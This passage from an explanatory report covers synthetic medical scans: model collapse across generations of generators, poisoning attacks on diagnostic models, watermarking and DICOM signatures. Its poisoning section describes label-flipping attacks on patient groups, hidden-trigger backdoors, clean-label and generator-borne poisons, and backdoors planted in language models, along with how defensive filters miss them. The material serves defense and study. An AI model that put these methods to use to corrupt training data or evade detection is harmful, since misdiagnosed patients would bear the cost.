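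Random sampling error explains almost none of the damage. Under the (1 − 1/n) rule, a set of 5,534 images would lose about 0.07% of its variance over four generations. The rest must have come from the generator's own errors, so the amount of damage depends on the generator. This one was small, trained from scratch and limited to low-resolution images. A better one would presumably add less error per round, but nobody has tested that on scans.

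The team used a diagnostic model to estimate which findings the synthetic X-rays showed. The most common findings, an enlarged heart (64.8% of the real X-rays), pleural effusion (58.0%) and atelectasis (54.3%), stayed fairly stable. Consolidation (fluid or other material filling the lung's air spaces) and pneumonia had declined markedly by the fourth generation, and lung opacity became increasingly rare. The paper's abstract lists effusions among the findings that vanished from synthetic content, but that refers to the team's text models, not its images.

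The apparent patients also became more alike, with ages clustering around 60 and the male share rising from 53% to 70%. Chance would typically move that share by only about 1.3 points over four generations of this size, so the generator was probably biased toward male anatomy.

The team's software could also have misread the images. Generated X-rays have no recorded sex or age, so software must have estimated both, and software trained on sharp, real X-rays may misclassify a blurred female chest as male. Similarly, a faint consolidation might still be present in a fourth-generation image but be too smeared for the diagnostic model to recognize. Physicians reviewed some of the team's generated text, but radiologists did not review the images.

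The paper's figures for the fourth generation also differ between its experiments. The age gap in the table is the average number of years the ages would have to shift to match those of the real patients.

| Experiment | Synthetic images per generation | FID | Male share | Age gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 5,534 | 115.9 | 70% | Not given |
| Baseline for mixing in real data | Not given | 98.2 | 69.5% | 10.30 |
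| Volume test, fixed size | 500 | About 192 | 74.2% | 9.19 |
| Volume test, growing size | 1,000 rising to 2,500 | About 172 | 74.2% | 9.99 |

The FID of 98.2 presumably belongs to the fully synthetic mixture, though the paper doesn't say. The number of training images explains some of the spread. How the team calculated FID may explain more, because FID tends to be higher when computed from fewer images, and the paper gives two sample sizes for the calculation, 5,534 and 1,384. The direction of change is the same in every row, so it is more trustworthy than any single number.

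### What slowed the decline

The same team tried three remedies. The first was to mix real X-rays into every generation, at 25%, 50% or 75% of the training data. Image quality declined less as the real share rose. The age gap was 10.30 years without real images, 10.46 at 25%, 8.63 at 50% and 7.64 at 75%. The two fully synthetic runs in the table with known age gaps and fixed conditions differ by 1.1 years (10.30 and 9.19), so only the improvement at 75% is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

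The male share came closest to that of the real patients, at 52.6%, with 50% real data rather than 75%. The researchers conclude that at least 50% to 75% real data may be necessary, and that the best proportion probably depends on the measure.

That age gap also shrank less than it would have if errors added up as in the earlier example of male patients. In that case, after four generations, a generator trained on 75% real data would have about a third of the error of a fully synthetic chain. The actual figure was about three-quarters. One explanation is that most of the age error arises in a single round of generation, in which case keeping real data stops the error from growing but can't remove it.

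Adding more synthetic images, the second remedy, barely helped. By the fourth generation, the growing set was five times as large as the fixed one, yet its FID was only about 10% lower and its male share was identical. Both sets were smaller than the one in the main experiment, so the test provides little evidence about very large synthetic collections. The result fits the theory, since extra samples reduce random error but not a generator's consistent mistakes.

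The third was to filter out poor images before mixing. The team scored each synthetic X-ray on its contrast, edges and Inception network features, and discarded the worst-scoring quarter. With 25% real data, filtering improved the fourth generation's FID by 40%, nearly to the level reached with 50% real data and no filtering. Filtering on Inception features may account for much of that gain, because FID is calculated from the same features. Many of the discarded images showed no visible disease, but neither do normal X-rays, so a filter like this could distort the mix of healthy and sick patients.

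Mixing and filtering both require a set of images known to be real. The team had one because it had created all the synthetic images itself. A developer who adds "real" scans from a contaminated collection to each generation would be adding some synthetic ones back. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* proposes a way for a generator to benefit from its own output, but this also requires the developer to know which images the generator made.

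### How the loop could reach a diagnostic model

A diagnostic model produces no images, so it can't start a loop of repeated training on generated scans. Someone would have to train a generator on a contaminated dataset, and the generator's images would have to enter another dataset unmarked. Both steps would have to happen again for each additional round, with a new generator trained on the latest dataset, before a developer trained a diagnostic model on the result.

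At low levels of contamination, repeated training adds little error beyond the first generation. If 2% of every generator's training images came from its predecessor, 0.04% (0.02 × 0.02) would be two generations removed from real patients, and 0.0008% would be three removed. Almost all the errors a diagnostic model picked up from such data would be first-generation errors. Full replacement, the scheme that produced the 115.9, is the worst case, and it is unlikely for common findings because older collections that predate modern generators are still available.

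Rare findings are again at greater risk. If 800 of the 900 scans showing a rare disease are synthetic, a new generator would learn the disease from images that are 89% synthetic. If developers then used each new generator to fill the same gap in the next dataset, at the same proportion, an error that every generator adds would grow to 3.4 times its original size after four generations, compared with 4 times under full replacement, and would eventually level off at nine times. The collection as a whole could still be more than 95% real, and its overall FID might hardly change.

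People who create synthetic scans to make up for a shortage of real ones are the most likely to start this version of the loop, because the shortage will probably still exist when the next generator comes out. They would also have the fewest real cases to help them notice the drift.

*Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) studied loops of image generators and models that write captions for images. Adding more models to the loop could speed up model collapse, unless the added models had learned from human-made data and did not change afterward. A medical version might use one model to draft radiology reports and another to turn those reports into X-rays. This result suggests it would be safer to train the report-drafting model on radiologists' own reports and never retrain it on the loop's output.

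*Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, an article on computer models of individual patients, recommends that developers cap the ratio of synthetic to real data in advance, keep the real data when they add synthetic data, and permanently set aside some real examples that they never use for training. Developers could then compare each new generator against the same real patients. Comparing it only with the previous generator would let a gradual drift go unnoticed.

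Diagnostic models can also form a loop without an image generator, by learning from labels that earlier models produced. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* studies this loop mathematically. Hospitals could create something similar if developers trained each new version of their reporting software on labels from reports that the previous version had drafted. If each version omitted one in ten of the remaining pneumothorax cases, only 66% would still have the right label after four rounds (0.9⁴). When He and colleagues trained successive report-writing models on their predecessors' reports about 9,781 real chest X-rays, the share of reports that stated "no acute findings" despite a confirmed abnormality rose from 13% to 40% in four generations.

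## Deliberate poisoning with synthetic or altered scans

In data poisoning, someone deliberately alters training data to change how the resulting model behaves, whereas most of the problems described so far could arise without anyone meaning harm. The poisoner may add synthetic scans, edit real ones or change only the labels. Generated images make some forms of poisoning easier but aren't required.

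### What a poisoner might want

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, sorts attacks by their aim. An untargeted attack makes a model worse overall. A targeted attack causes errors on chosen cases, such as one patient's scan or every patient in one group, without changing the model's other answers. A backdoor attack trains the model to give a chosen answer when an image contains a hidden trigger, a pattern that the attacker can add later.

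| | Intent | Dose | Do ordinary test scores reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental contamination | None | Whatever happens to get in | Often not, because a random split puts synthetic images in the test set too |
| General degradation | Make the model useless | Large, often 20% of the data or more | Yes, if the test data is clean |
| Errors on a chosen group or disease | Harm particular patients | A large share of that group's cases, but perhaps a small share of the dataset | Only if developers report results for that group |
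| Hidden trigger | Control the answer on chosen images | 1% in one test on X-rays | No, because ordinary test images lack the trigger |

The 20% figure comes from earlier experiments that Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) cite in *Nightshade*. A poisoner can often do as much damage as accidental errors with fewer images, because accidental errors partly cancel out, whereas a poisoner can choose images that all push the model the same way.

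Untargeted poisoning, which aims to lower a model's overall accuracy, is the easiest kind to notice. *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning* tested it on electrocardiograms rather than scans. With the largest number of malicious participants, it cut a model's accuracy from 88.87% to 33.87%, and no developer would release such a model. Targeted poisoning lowered accuracy far less.

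### Missed pneumonia in one group of patients

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack on specific patient groups that used no synthetic images. The experiment used 26,684 chest X-rays from a pneumonia detection competition. For one group at a time, such as women or patients under 20, the researchers changed some share of the "pneumonia" labels in the training data, from none to all, to "no finding". They did not change the test labels.

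With three-quarters of the labels flipped, the models missed significantly more pneumonia in the targeted group (women or young patients), but their performance across all patients did not change significantly. The AUROC within the targeted group also barely changed, probably because the models lowered their scores for the whole group and still ranked sick patients above healthy ones.

The researchers altered few labels, since they relabeled only the pneumonia cases among patients under 20, who supplied 1,071 of the 18,507 training images (less than 6%). Errors in a small group also have little effect on the overall miss rate. If a group accounts for 6% of pneumonia patients and the model's miss rate for that group rises from 20% to 50%, the overall miss rate rises by only 1.8 percentage points.

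Even reporting results separately for each group may not expose the attack. With half of the labels flipped, the models' miss rate was still 4 points lower for young patients than for patients overall. With three-quarters flipped, it was 5 points higher. At some fraction in between, the two rates would have matched, and a developer would have noticed the damage only by comparing the model with one trained on clean labels.

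Models trained to miss pneumonia in women also missed it in women's X-rays from other hospitals, in the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR collections. But testing on these collections did not reveal the models' errors on young patients, because the collections contain hardly any patients under 20.

Women were easier to target than men with one network design but harder to target with two others. Patients under 20 were the easiest age group to target with all three.

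### Hidden triggers

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) planted a trigger in a public set of 4,708 training X-rays labeled as pneumonia or normal. An attack counted as successful when the model gave the attacker's chosen label to a test X-ray that carried the trigger and belonged to the other class. Tamang averaged the results over five runs.

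| Poisoned share | Poisoned images (approximate) | Accuracy on ordinary X-rays | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 86.6% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 47 | 86.9% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 235 | 86.2% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 471 | 75.6% | 100% |

At poisoning rates of 1% and 5%, a developer could not have detected the attack from the model's ordinary accuracy. At 10%, accuracy varied widely between runs, so using too many poisoned images might reveal the attack.

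The unchanged accuracy is consistent with the earlier limit of two percentage points for accidental contamination at a 1% share. That limit does not protect against a trigger, because ordinary patients' scans do not contain the trigger.

Tamang's X-rays were only 28 by 28 pixels and the network was small, so the amount of poisoned data needed to attack a full-size clinical model could be quite different. *Secure yet fragile* tested triggers in federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging their scans. With the standard way of combining the hospitals' contributions, attack success reached 99.93% on one set of tissue images and 100% on another. Another way of combining them held attack success to 0% on CT images of organs but was highly vulnerable on one of the tissue sets.

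An attacker who relies on a trigger has to tamper with both the training data and the scan of the patient they want misdiagnosed. An attack on a group of patients requires tampering only with the training data, and the errors then continue without further effort. This makes group attacks more worrying than trigger attacks for patients in general.

*BAPLe++* (2026) considers attackers who tamper with a learned prompt instead of the dataset. A learned prompt is a small add-on that adapts a large medical model to a particular task. A hospital could download a poisoned prompt from a public site, or supply clean data to a company that returns one. In either case, auditing the hospital's scans would not reveal the tampering.

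### How many poisoned images are enough

The smallest poisoning doses in the literature come from studies of text. According to NYU Langone, its researchers simulated an attack on the Pile, a large text collection used to train language models. In their 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper on the attack, Daniel Alber and colleagues reported that replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the corrupted models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks.

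*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. The models' training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments), so the poisoned share was smaller for larger models.

Both results concern text and may not apply to scans. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI, however large the dataset. The image experiments behind that figure mostly used standard sets of everyday photographs. The paper opens with a hypothetical radiology model that learns to miss lung cancers in certain demographic groups after training on a million images,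 250 of them poisoned.

Evidence from image generators points the other way. Nightshade makes nearly invisible changes to pictures so that a generator trained on them learns, for example, to draw a cat when asked for a dog. Shan and colleagues built it to help artists deter companies from using their work without permission. When they trained a generator from scratch, the number of poisoned images they needed grew in proportion to the number of clean images of related subjects, averaging about 2% of that number.

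These findings are compatible if the attacks work differently. A trigger normally appears nowhere in clean data, so no clean example counteracts the poisoned ones. An attack that changes the meaning of "dog" has to outweigh the correctly captioned images of dogs. Abtahi's lung cancer example is closer to the second case, because the clean data would include correctly labeled cancers from the targeted groups. Souly's result therefore only weakly supports the figure of 250.

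If the 2% rule held for scans, which nobody seems to have tested, corrupting a finding with 50,000 real examples would take 1,000 poisoned images and corrupting one with 500 would take ten, so rare diseases would again be the easiest to corrupt. A model adapted to a small medical dataset may also be easier to poison than the size of its original training data suggests. Shan's team needed only about 100 images to corrupt one subject in generators that had already learned from roughly 986,000 related images, presumably because the poison was diluted mainly by the 100,000 new images in the update.

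Some medical writers have overstated Nightshade's power. Maertens, Brykman and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the unseen peril*, write that 300 Nightshade images will corrupt an image generator "entirely", but Shan's paper does not support this. With 50 images aimed at one subject, the attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time. With 300, the rate was 97% for the targeted subject but only 6% for subjects distant in meaning, about the normal error rate of a clean generator. Damaging a whole generator took 25,000 images, 100 for each of 250 subjects, which raised its FID (higher is worse) from 15.0 to 39.6.

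Nightshade targets generators, but a diagnostic model may be vulnerable to similar changes. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) reports that it lowered the sensitivity of a medical image classifier.

### What realistic synthetic scans change

In 2019, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues introduced CT-GAN, a tool that adds lung tumors to CT scans or removes them. The altered scans misled both radiologists and a cancer detection model. The researchers also intercepted and changed scans inside a working hospital's network, with the hospital's permission. The attack targeted individual diagnoses, and the researchers did not train a model on the altered scans.

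Editing scans has since become much easier, because commercial image generators can now add or remove lesions. Detection software still misses some of CT-GAN's edits. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) shows that a diffusion model can alter an X-ray enough to change a classifier's answer while clinicians still see largely the same diagnosis. Like CT-GAN, this attack changes the scan given to the diagnostic model, not the model's training data.

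Someone who wants to poison training data no longer needs a real patient's file. An attacker using CT-GAN had to reach a scan inside a hospital. A generated X-ray has no original, so a poisoner could contribute it to an open dataset without altering anyone's record. This is also the attack's weak point, because a curator who asks for the matching exam will find that there isn't one.

Generated scans may also pass an inspection that would catch cruder poisoning. A radiologist who reread the X-rays in Kulkarni's experiment could have found the flipped labels. *SAGE* (2026) describes clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned image matches its label, so a radiologist would find nothing to correct. A poisoner with a generator could produce any number of correctly labeled scans without duplicating existing ones. The harm would come from what the images had in common or left out, as it does with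 accidental shortcuts and missing forms of disease.

The poison could come from the image generator. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes a diffusion model that follows its users' prompts but hides a trigger in some of its images. A classifier trained on those images acquires the backdoor. In medicine, this could happen even to a team that documents every synthetic image it uses, because knowing that an image is synthetic doesn't reveal that its generator has been tampered with.

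No published experiment appears to have poisoned a diagnostic model with realistic, wholly generated scans. Such an attack might be harder than it sounds, since Shahriyar's classifier caught most of the SynthCheX images. But those images came from an ordinary generator, and a poisoner could test images against detection software before submitting them. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) points out that overall success rates hide how much harder some cases are to attack than others, which can make attacks look more reliable than they are.

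### Defenses and their limits

Developers can look for poisoned images by examining a trained model's internal responses to the training images. Tamang's clustering method uses these responses to split the images that share a label into two groups. If one group is a clear minority, the method flags it as possibly poisoned. On the X-rays, it found more than 99% of the poisoned images at every level of poisoning tested and flagged none of the 4,708 clean ones.

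The same method found none of the poisoned images in a set of everyday photographs at a 10% dose, even though the trigger worked 97.2% of the time. A second method, which looks for images that stand out from the rest of their class, did little better than chance. The clustering method probably failed because it ignores any group larger than 35% of its class, and at that dose about half of the target class was poisoned. The assumption that suspect images are a minority of their class could also fail for a rare disease if most of its examples were synthetic.

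Filters that work before training also have limits. Shan's team added 300 Nightshade images per subject and tried several filters, each set to discard 10% of clean images:

| What the filter looks for | Poisoned images caught | Drop in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Images the model finds unusually hard to learn | 47% | Under 5% |
| Images that do not match their captions | 47% | Under 4% |
| Images with an unusual effect on the model's updates | Under 32% | Not given |

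After the first filter, 159 of the 300 images remained, more than the attack needed. The caption filter caught 89% of crudely mislabeled images, so it would still stop a less skilled attacker. Discarding 10% of clean images is also a drawback in medicine. It would remove about 22,000 of CheXpert's 224,316 X-rays, and X-rays of unusual patients would probably be overrepresented among those removed.

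Another approach is to remove the poison and keep the image. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, which estimates the pattern that tools like Nightshade add and subtracts it. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that general image generators can remove these patterns by redrawing the picture, often with better results than LightShed. Redrawing works for art, but a redrawn scan is partly synthetic, and the process might erase a small nodule.

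Curators can compare suspicious images with a trusted reference set. *SAGE* proposes using verified examples to clean the rest of the data. Developers can also test the finished model on trusted scans, but this won't reveal a trigger that none of those scans contains, and the test set needs enough patients from every group. With 40 sick patients from a group and a true sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error is about ±12 percentage points, so a poisoned model could miss several more of them without being detected. Narrowing the margin to ±3 points would require nearly 700 sick patients from that group.

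Access control limits who can change the data. The American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine published security guidelines in 2025, and they advise combining physical, technical and administrative safeguards, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026). Such measures make an attack like CT-GAN's harder. They do less against insiders, whom Abtahi and colleagues consider the most realistic threat, because technicians and research coordinators add scans as part of their jobs. They also don't protect a public dataset that accepts images from anyone.

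Abtahi and colleagues also suggest running several models, including older versions and products from different companies, and having radiologists review the cases where the models disagree. They describe the proposal as theoretical and say nobody has validated it. The method would fail if all the models had learned from the same poisoned images, which is possible because public collections overlap heavily.

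### Whether it has happened

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a real medical imaging dataset. Abtahi and colleagues describe their scenarios as "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents," and their estimate that detection would typically take 6 to 12 months comes from the same modeling.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, told Healthcare in Europe that there is no published data even on successful cyberattacks against hospital radiology departments, although he believes such attacks have increased sharply. Poisoning would be harder to recognize than an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers, because the model would keep working and its test scores could stay the same.

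Investigators would also have to prove intent. Nobody has shown, for example, whether the person who uploaded the stroke pictures Barnett investigated was careless or dishonest. A few hundred wrong labels in a chest X-ray collection would be just as ambiguous, because labeling software makes the same kind of mistake. To tell sabotage from error, investigators would need to know who supplied the images and who changed them, and many public datasets have no such record.

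## Marks and signatures on individual images

An image would be easier to trace if its file contained evidence of its origin. Makers of synthetic images can mark them as synthetic, which helps curators find images to remove. Hospitals can also have their scanners sign real images as they acquire them, so that curators have help identifying images to trust.

### Marks in the file's metadata

Scanners save images in a standard format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine). Each DICOM file has a header with details such as the patient's name, the exam date and the scanner model. Since 2024 the standard has included an optional header field called Synthetic Data, which can be YES or NO. According to DICOM's *Add Synthetic Data Flag* (2024), YES means that at least part of the content is artificial "rather than being a faithful representation of acquired data." Software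 that derives a new file from a synthetic one should carry the YES over.

Without this field, the header of a synthetic X-ray can look entirely real, because the standard allows it to name the scanner model that the image imitates and to list a tube voltage even though no X-ray tube was used. Curators can't conclude that an image is real because the field is missing, since software does not have to fill it in. According to the proposal, the field also won't stop people who insert fake scans into medical records, since they would ignore it.

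An older field, Image Type, is less useful for identifying synthetic images. DICOM's 2026 edition defines an ORIGINAL image as one whose pixel values are based on source data, and a DERIVED image as one whose pixel values come from other images. An X-ray generated from text fits neither definition. An X-ray generated from another image is DERIVED, but so is a compressed copy of a real X-ray.

Content Credentials do a similar job for ordinary picture files. They are signed metadata, in a format developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), that can list which tool made or processed a file and when. OpenAI warns that taking a screenshot or converting the file can remove them.

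### Marks in the pixels

An invisible watermark changes the picture itself, so it can survive the loss of the metadata. In a simple version, a secret pattern assigns +1 or −1 at random to each pixel of a 256 by 256 X-ray with brightness values from 0 to 255. The generator adds the pattern to the X-ray, which changes each pixel by one level, too little to notice.

A checker looks for the watermark by subtracting the X-ray's average brightness, multiplying each pixel by its value in the secret pattern, and adding up the results. The watermark contributes +1 at every pixel, for a total of 65,536. The X-ray's own brightness contributes positive and negative amounts that mostly cancel. If the brightness has a standard deviation of 40, these amounts typically add up to about 10,240 (40 × √65,536). The watermark's total is 6.4 times as large, so an unmarked X-ray would almost never score as high.

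Cropping the X-ray to a quarter of its area lowers that ratio to 3.2, if the checker can work out which part is left. About one unmarked X-ray in 1,500 would then score as high as a typical marked one. Shrinking the whole X-ray to 128 by 128 pixels instead lowers the ratio to 1.6, because each new pixel averages four old ones and the +1s and −1s partly cancel. About one unmarked X-ray in 18 would then score as high.

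Newer systems use neural networks to create and read the watermark, and developers can train them on distorted images to make it more durable. Several large companies now use such systems. OpenAI adds both Content Credentials and SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, to images from ChatGPT and its programming interface, except for a few models that it will soon retire, such as gpt-image-1. Google also puts SynthID in images from its own generators. According to *Made to Measure* (2026), Meta AI also uses invisible watermarks, and Adobe combines them with Content Credentials and digital fingerprints, which help software recognize an image after its metadata is gone.

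OpenAI and Google therefore now mark images from the kinds of generators that fooled the radiologists in Wang's study. But people can run openly available generators, such as Stable Diffusion, on their own computers, where nobody can make them add or keep a watermark. Someone who wants to pass off synthetic scans as real would have good reason to choose one of these generators.

### Checking a collection for marks

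OpenAI offers a public tool that checks an image for both of its marks. OpenAI's *Content provenance* warns that a "not detected" result does not show that an image is real. The metadata may be gone, the watermark may be too damaged to read, or the image may come from another company's generator. A curator would have to check each company's marks separately, if the company offers a way to do so.

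The tool is also a poor fit for hospital collections. It accepts PNG, JPEG, WebP and GIF images but not DICOM files, takes one file per request, and has strict rate limits. Curators would have to send patients' scans to an outside company, OpenAI, which many hospitals would not allow even though it states that it does not keep the files unless the law requires it.

A positive result shows only that an OpenAI tool processed the image. The image could be a fully synthetic X-ray or a real one that someone asked ChatGPT to brighten.

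### Tests of watermark survival

When OpenAI adopted SynthID in 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* described the watermark as designed to survive screenshots, resizing and compression. But OpenAI warns in its own guidance that cropping, added noise, screenshots and conversion to JPEG can make its marks harder to detect.

*VeriOrigin* (2026) tested whether watermarks could still be read from 500 non-medical pictures after compression, noise, blurring, cropping and shrinking. The paper's own system was the only one with consistent accuracy across all these changes, but it also altered the pictures most. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when a marked picture is closer to the original, was 31.95 decibels, compared with 42.79 for the best of the others. On a scale of 256 brightness levels, these correspond to typical changes of about 6.4 and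 1.8 levels per pixel. Some of the difference may arise because the new system also has to locate edits and because the systems worked at different resolutions.

The strongest shrinking in that test reduced pictures to 35% of their original width. People who build medical datasets often shrink images further. Shahriyar's team, for example, reduced every X-ray to 256 pixels on its longest side, which is 25% of the width of a 1,024-pixel image. *Made to Measure* also warns that results from standard test images may not carry over to a user's own images. This may apply to X-rays, because they are gray and have large smooth areas where a strong watermark would be easier to see.

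No published study appears to have measured how well SynthID, or any other commercial generator's watermark, survives in medical images. Medical watermarking studies mostly concern a different use, in which hospitals hide ownership or patient data in real scans. *Enhanced brain image security using a hybrid of lifting wavelet transform* hid data in 150 brain images and reported a signal-to-noise ratio of 67.81 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about a tenth of a brightness level. It placed the data outside the region of diagnostic interest, which protects the diagnosis, but cropping could remove the data.

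### What a watermark could do to a diagnosis

A high signal-to-noise ratio doesn't prove that a watermark is harmless, because the ratio averages the change over the whole image, whereas a radiologist may depend on a few pixels at the edge of a lesion. *A fast and semi-fragile high-capacity digital watermarking system for MRI images* compared marked MRI images with the originals after added noise. For two rival methods, the differences showed visible outlines of the anatomy, which the researchers suggest could interfere with reading the scan. They did not test whether any radiologist's diagnosis changed.

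The concern that a watermark could cause a harmful misreading applies mainly to real or edited scans, since a wholly synthetic X-ray has no patient. The effect of watermarks on models matters for both kinds of image. *Nested Attention Network for Robust Medical Image Segmentation Under Digital Watermarking* argues that researchers need to check whether watermarks change how software outlines organs and lesions.

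A watermark that survives resizing also reaches any diagnostic model trained on the image, and could become a shortcut like a generator's other traces. *X-Mark* (2026) uses a similar effect on purpose, hiding patterns in chest X-rays so that a dataset's owner can tell from a model's behavior whether it was trained on them. The method is a backdoor like those that poisoners use, but it keeps the labels correct and is meant to protect the dataset.

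### Signing real images at the scanner

DICOM has long allowed a scanner to sign the images it creates. A digital signature lets anyone check which device or organization signed a file and whether the signed parts have changed since. With the method in DICOM's 2024 edition and its 2026 edition, signing and checking work as follows:

1. The scanner saves the image with its identification numbers, creation time and equipment details.
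2. Software runs the pixels and these details through a hash function, which turns them into a short number. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different number.
3. The software encrypts the hash with a private key that belongs to the scanner or its manufacturer.
4. It stores the result in the file as the signature, along with a certificate that names the key's owner and contains the matching public key. It can also add a certified timestamp.
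5. The recipient recalculates the hash, decrypts the signature with the public key, and compares the two numbers. As LEADTOOLS's *Working with DICOM Digital Signatures* explains, they are extremely unlikely to match if someone has altered any of the signed data.

An example with small numbers shows why only the holder of the private key can sign. Suppose the hash is 4, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The scanner calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, so the signature is 16. The recipient calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 and matches the hash. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and the best known methods for working them out would take impractically long.

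A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the file, but not that the image came from a patient, so an insider with access to the key could sign a generated X-ray. Each hospital or other site also decides how to issue and check certificates, so a curator who collects scans from 50 hospitals might need to verify 50 sets of certificates. A genuine scan can still have the wrong diagnosis attached. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, makes the general point that a verified source does not make content accurate.

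RSNA's press release on Tordjman's study recommends automatically attaching a signature linked to the technologist when the scanner captures the image. DICOM already has a similar feature in its authorization profile, which lets a technician or physician who approves an image have the system sign it. The signature later proves that the pixels are the ones that person saw.

### From the scanner to a shared dataset

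The table traces an image from its creation to its appearance on a public website. The Synthetic Data field, Content Credentials and watermark apply to a generated X-ray, while the signature applies to a real one. The watermark column is partly a judgment because the tests it relies on used non-medical pictures.

| Step | Synthetic Data field | Content Credentials | Watermark | Scanner's signature |
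|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created | Present if the software sets it | Present if the generator adds them | Present if the generator adds it | Present if the scanner signs |
| Stored in a hospital archive | Kept | Probably lost in conversion to DICOM | Probably kept | Kept, or replaced when the archive forwards the image |
| De-identified | Normally kept | Lost | Probably kept | Removed |
| Exported as PNG | Lost | Lost | Probably kept | Lost |
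| Exported as JPG | Lost | Lost | Weakened | Lost |
| Resized for training | Lost | Lost | Weakened, perhaps unreadable | Lost |
| Re-uploaded | Lost | Lost | Whatever is left | Lost |

An archive that forwards a signed image, such as a real X-ray, may have to replace the signature. Under DICOM's rules for handling signatures, a conforming system checks the signatures it receives, removes any that permitted formatting changes may have broken, and adds its own. The next recipient then has to trust the archive's check instead of the scanner's signature.

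DICOM's 2026 rules on de-identification, the removal of patient details, require software to delete signatures because they contain the signer's certificate. The software must also replace the image's identification number, which the signature covers, so the signature would fail verification even if it stayed in the file. The software could check the old signature and add its own, but the standard does not require this.

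Someone has to convert the generated X-ray from PNG to DICOM before it can enter the archive, and that person decides whether to set the Synthetic Data field. If they set it, the field should survive de-identification, because DICOM's list of details to remove generally doesn't include short codes such as YES and NO. But software that keeps only an approved list of fields could still remove it.

Exporting medical images as ordinary picture files removes the evidence needed to check a signature or a hash. Wang and colleagues exported their hospital's X-rays as high-quality JPGs, a common and legitimate step that dropped the DICOM headers. If the X-rays had been signed, nobody could have checked the signatures from the JPGs. JPG compression also changes pixel values, so the original hash could not be recomputed from the JPGs.

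Wang's study also used different file formats, JPG for the real X-rays and PNG for the generated ones. Converting everything to PNG after merging two such sets would leave traces of JPG compression in the real images, which a model could learn to use as another shortcut.

By the time images reach a training set, a real X-ray has no proof that it is real, and a generated one has at most a damaged watermark. Curators could preserve more evidence by checking signatures and marks before export and recording the results separately from the images.

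### Scans that are neither clearly real nor clearly synthetic

AI-processed scans are a problem for both strategies. Under DICOM's definition for newer CT and MRI formats, an image is ORIGINAL if software reconstructed it directly from the scanner's sensor data and DERIVED if software calculated it from other images. An AI program that builds a CT image from the detector's raw measurements would normally produce an ORIGINAL image, while a program that removes noise from a finished image would produce a DERIVED image. Both can contain fine texture that a neural network generated and the scanner never measured.

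The Synthetic Data field is also ambiguous. An MRI sequence that software generated and the scanner never ran seems to call for YES, but the maker of a noise-removal program could argue that its output still faithfully represents the patient. If hospitals set the field to YES for every AI-denoised CT, curators who exclude synthetic images would lose scans of many real patients, but if hospitals leave it blank, the texture the software invented goes unmarked.

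A signature shows only that an image hasn't changed since it was signed. If an AI program runs inside the scanner, the scanner signs the program's output like any other image, so a signed image may still be synthetic.

### How widely hospitals use them

Both DICOM measures, the Synthetic Data field and scanner signatures, are optional. The standard does not require signatures even from equipment that supports them. Innolitics, a medical imaging software developer, had the Synthetic Data field in its online copy of the standard by April 2024, but there appears to be no published count of how many generators or hospitals use the field, and none for scanner signatures.

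The signature rules are also out of date. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft for the DICOM committee by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, says that some of the old methods, including the hash function SHA-1, are still in use and that most systems no longer support the certificate format. It proposes newer methods and longer keys but would keep signing optional.

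Signing also can't authenticate old archives. A hospital could sign its 2015 X-rays today, but the signatures would show only that the files had not changed since they were signed.

If half of the 200 synthetic images in the earlier collection of 10,000 X-rays came from generators that add watermarks, and half of those watermarks were still readable, a curator could remove 50 synthetic images and lose almost no real ones. About 1.5% of the remaining collection would still be synthetic. The radiologist in the earlier example caught 90 synthetic images but also flagged about 745 real X-rays.

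If a fifth of the 9,800 real X-rays had a signature that a trusted hospital checked before export, keeping only those 1,960 would remove every synthetic image, unless someone had misused a key. It would also discard 7,840 real X-rays. The signed X-rays would be more useful as a trusted set for testing diagnostic models and choosing the cut-off for detection software. They would probably come mostly from newer scanners and better-equipped hospitals, so results on them might not apply to other patients.

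## Dataset records, platform rules and law

Metadata, signatures and watermarks tend to disappear when someone exports or shrinks an image. A written record distributed with the dataset can keep the same information, along with facts that no single file contains, such as how the curators chose the patients. Few collections have a good record. Kirchhoff and colleagues compare their own collection of 3D scans with 12 earlier ones, and rate the information about the images' origins as limited in ten of them. The other two have only file names.

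### What a useful record contains

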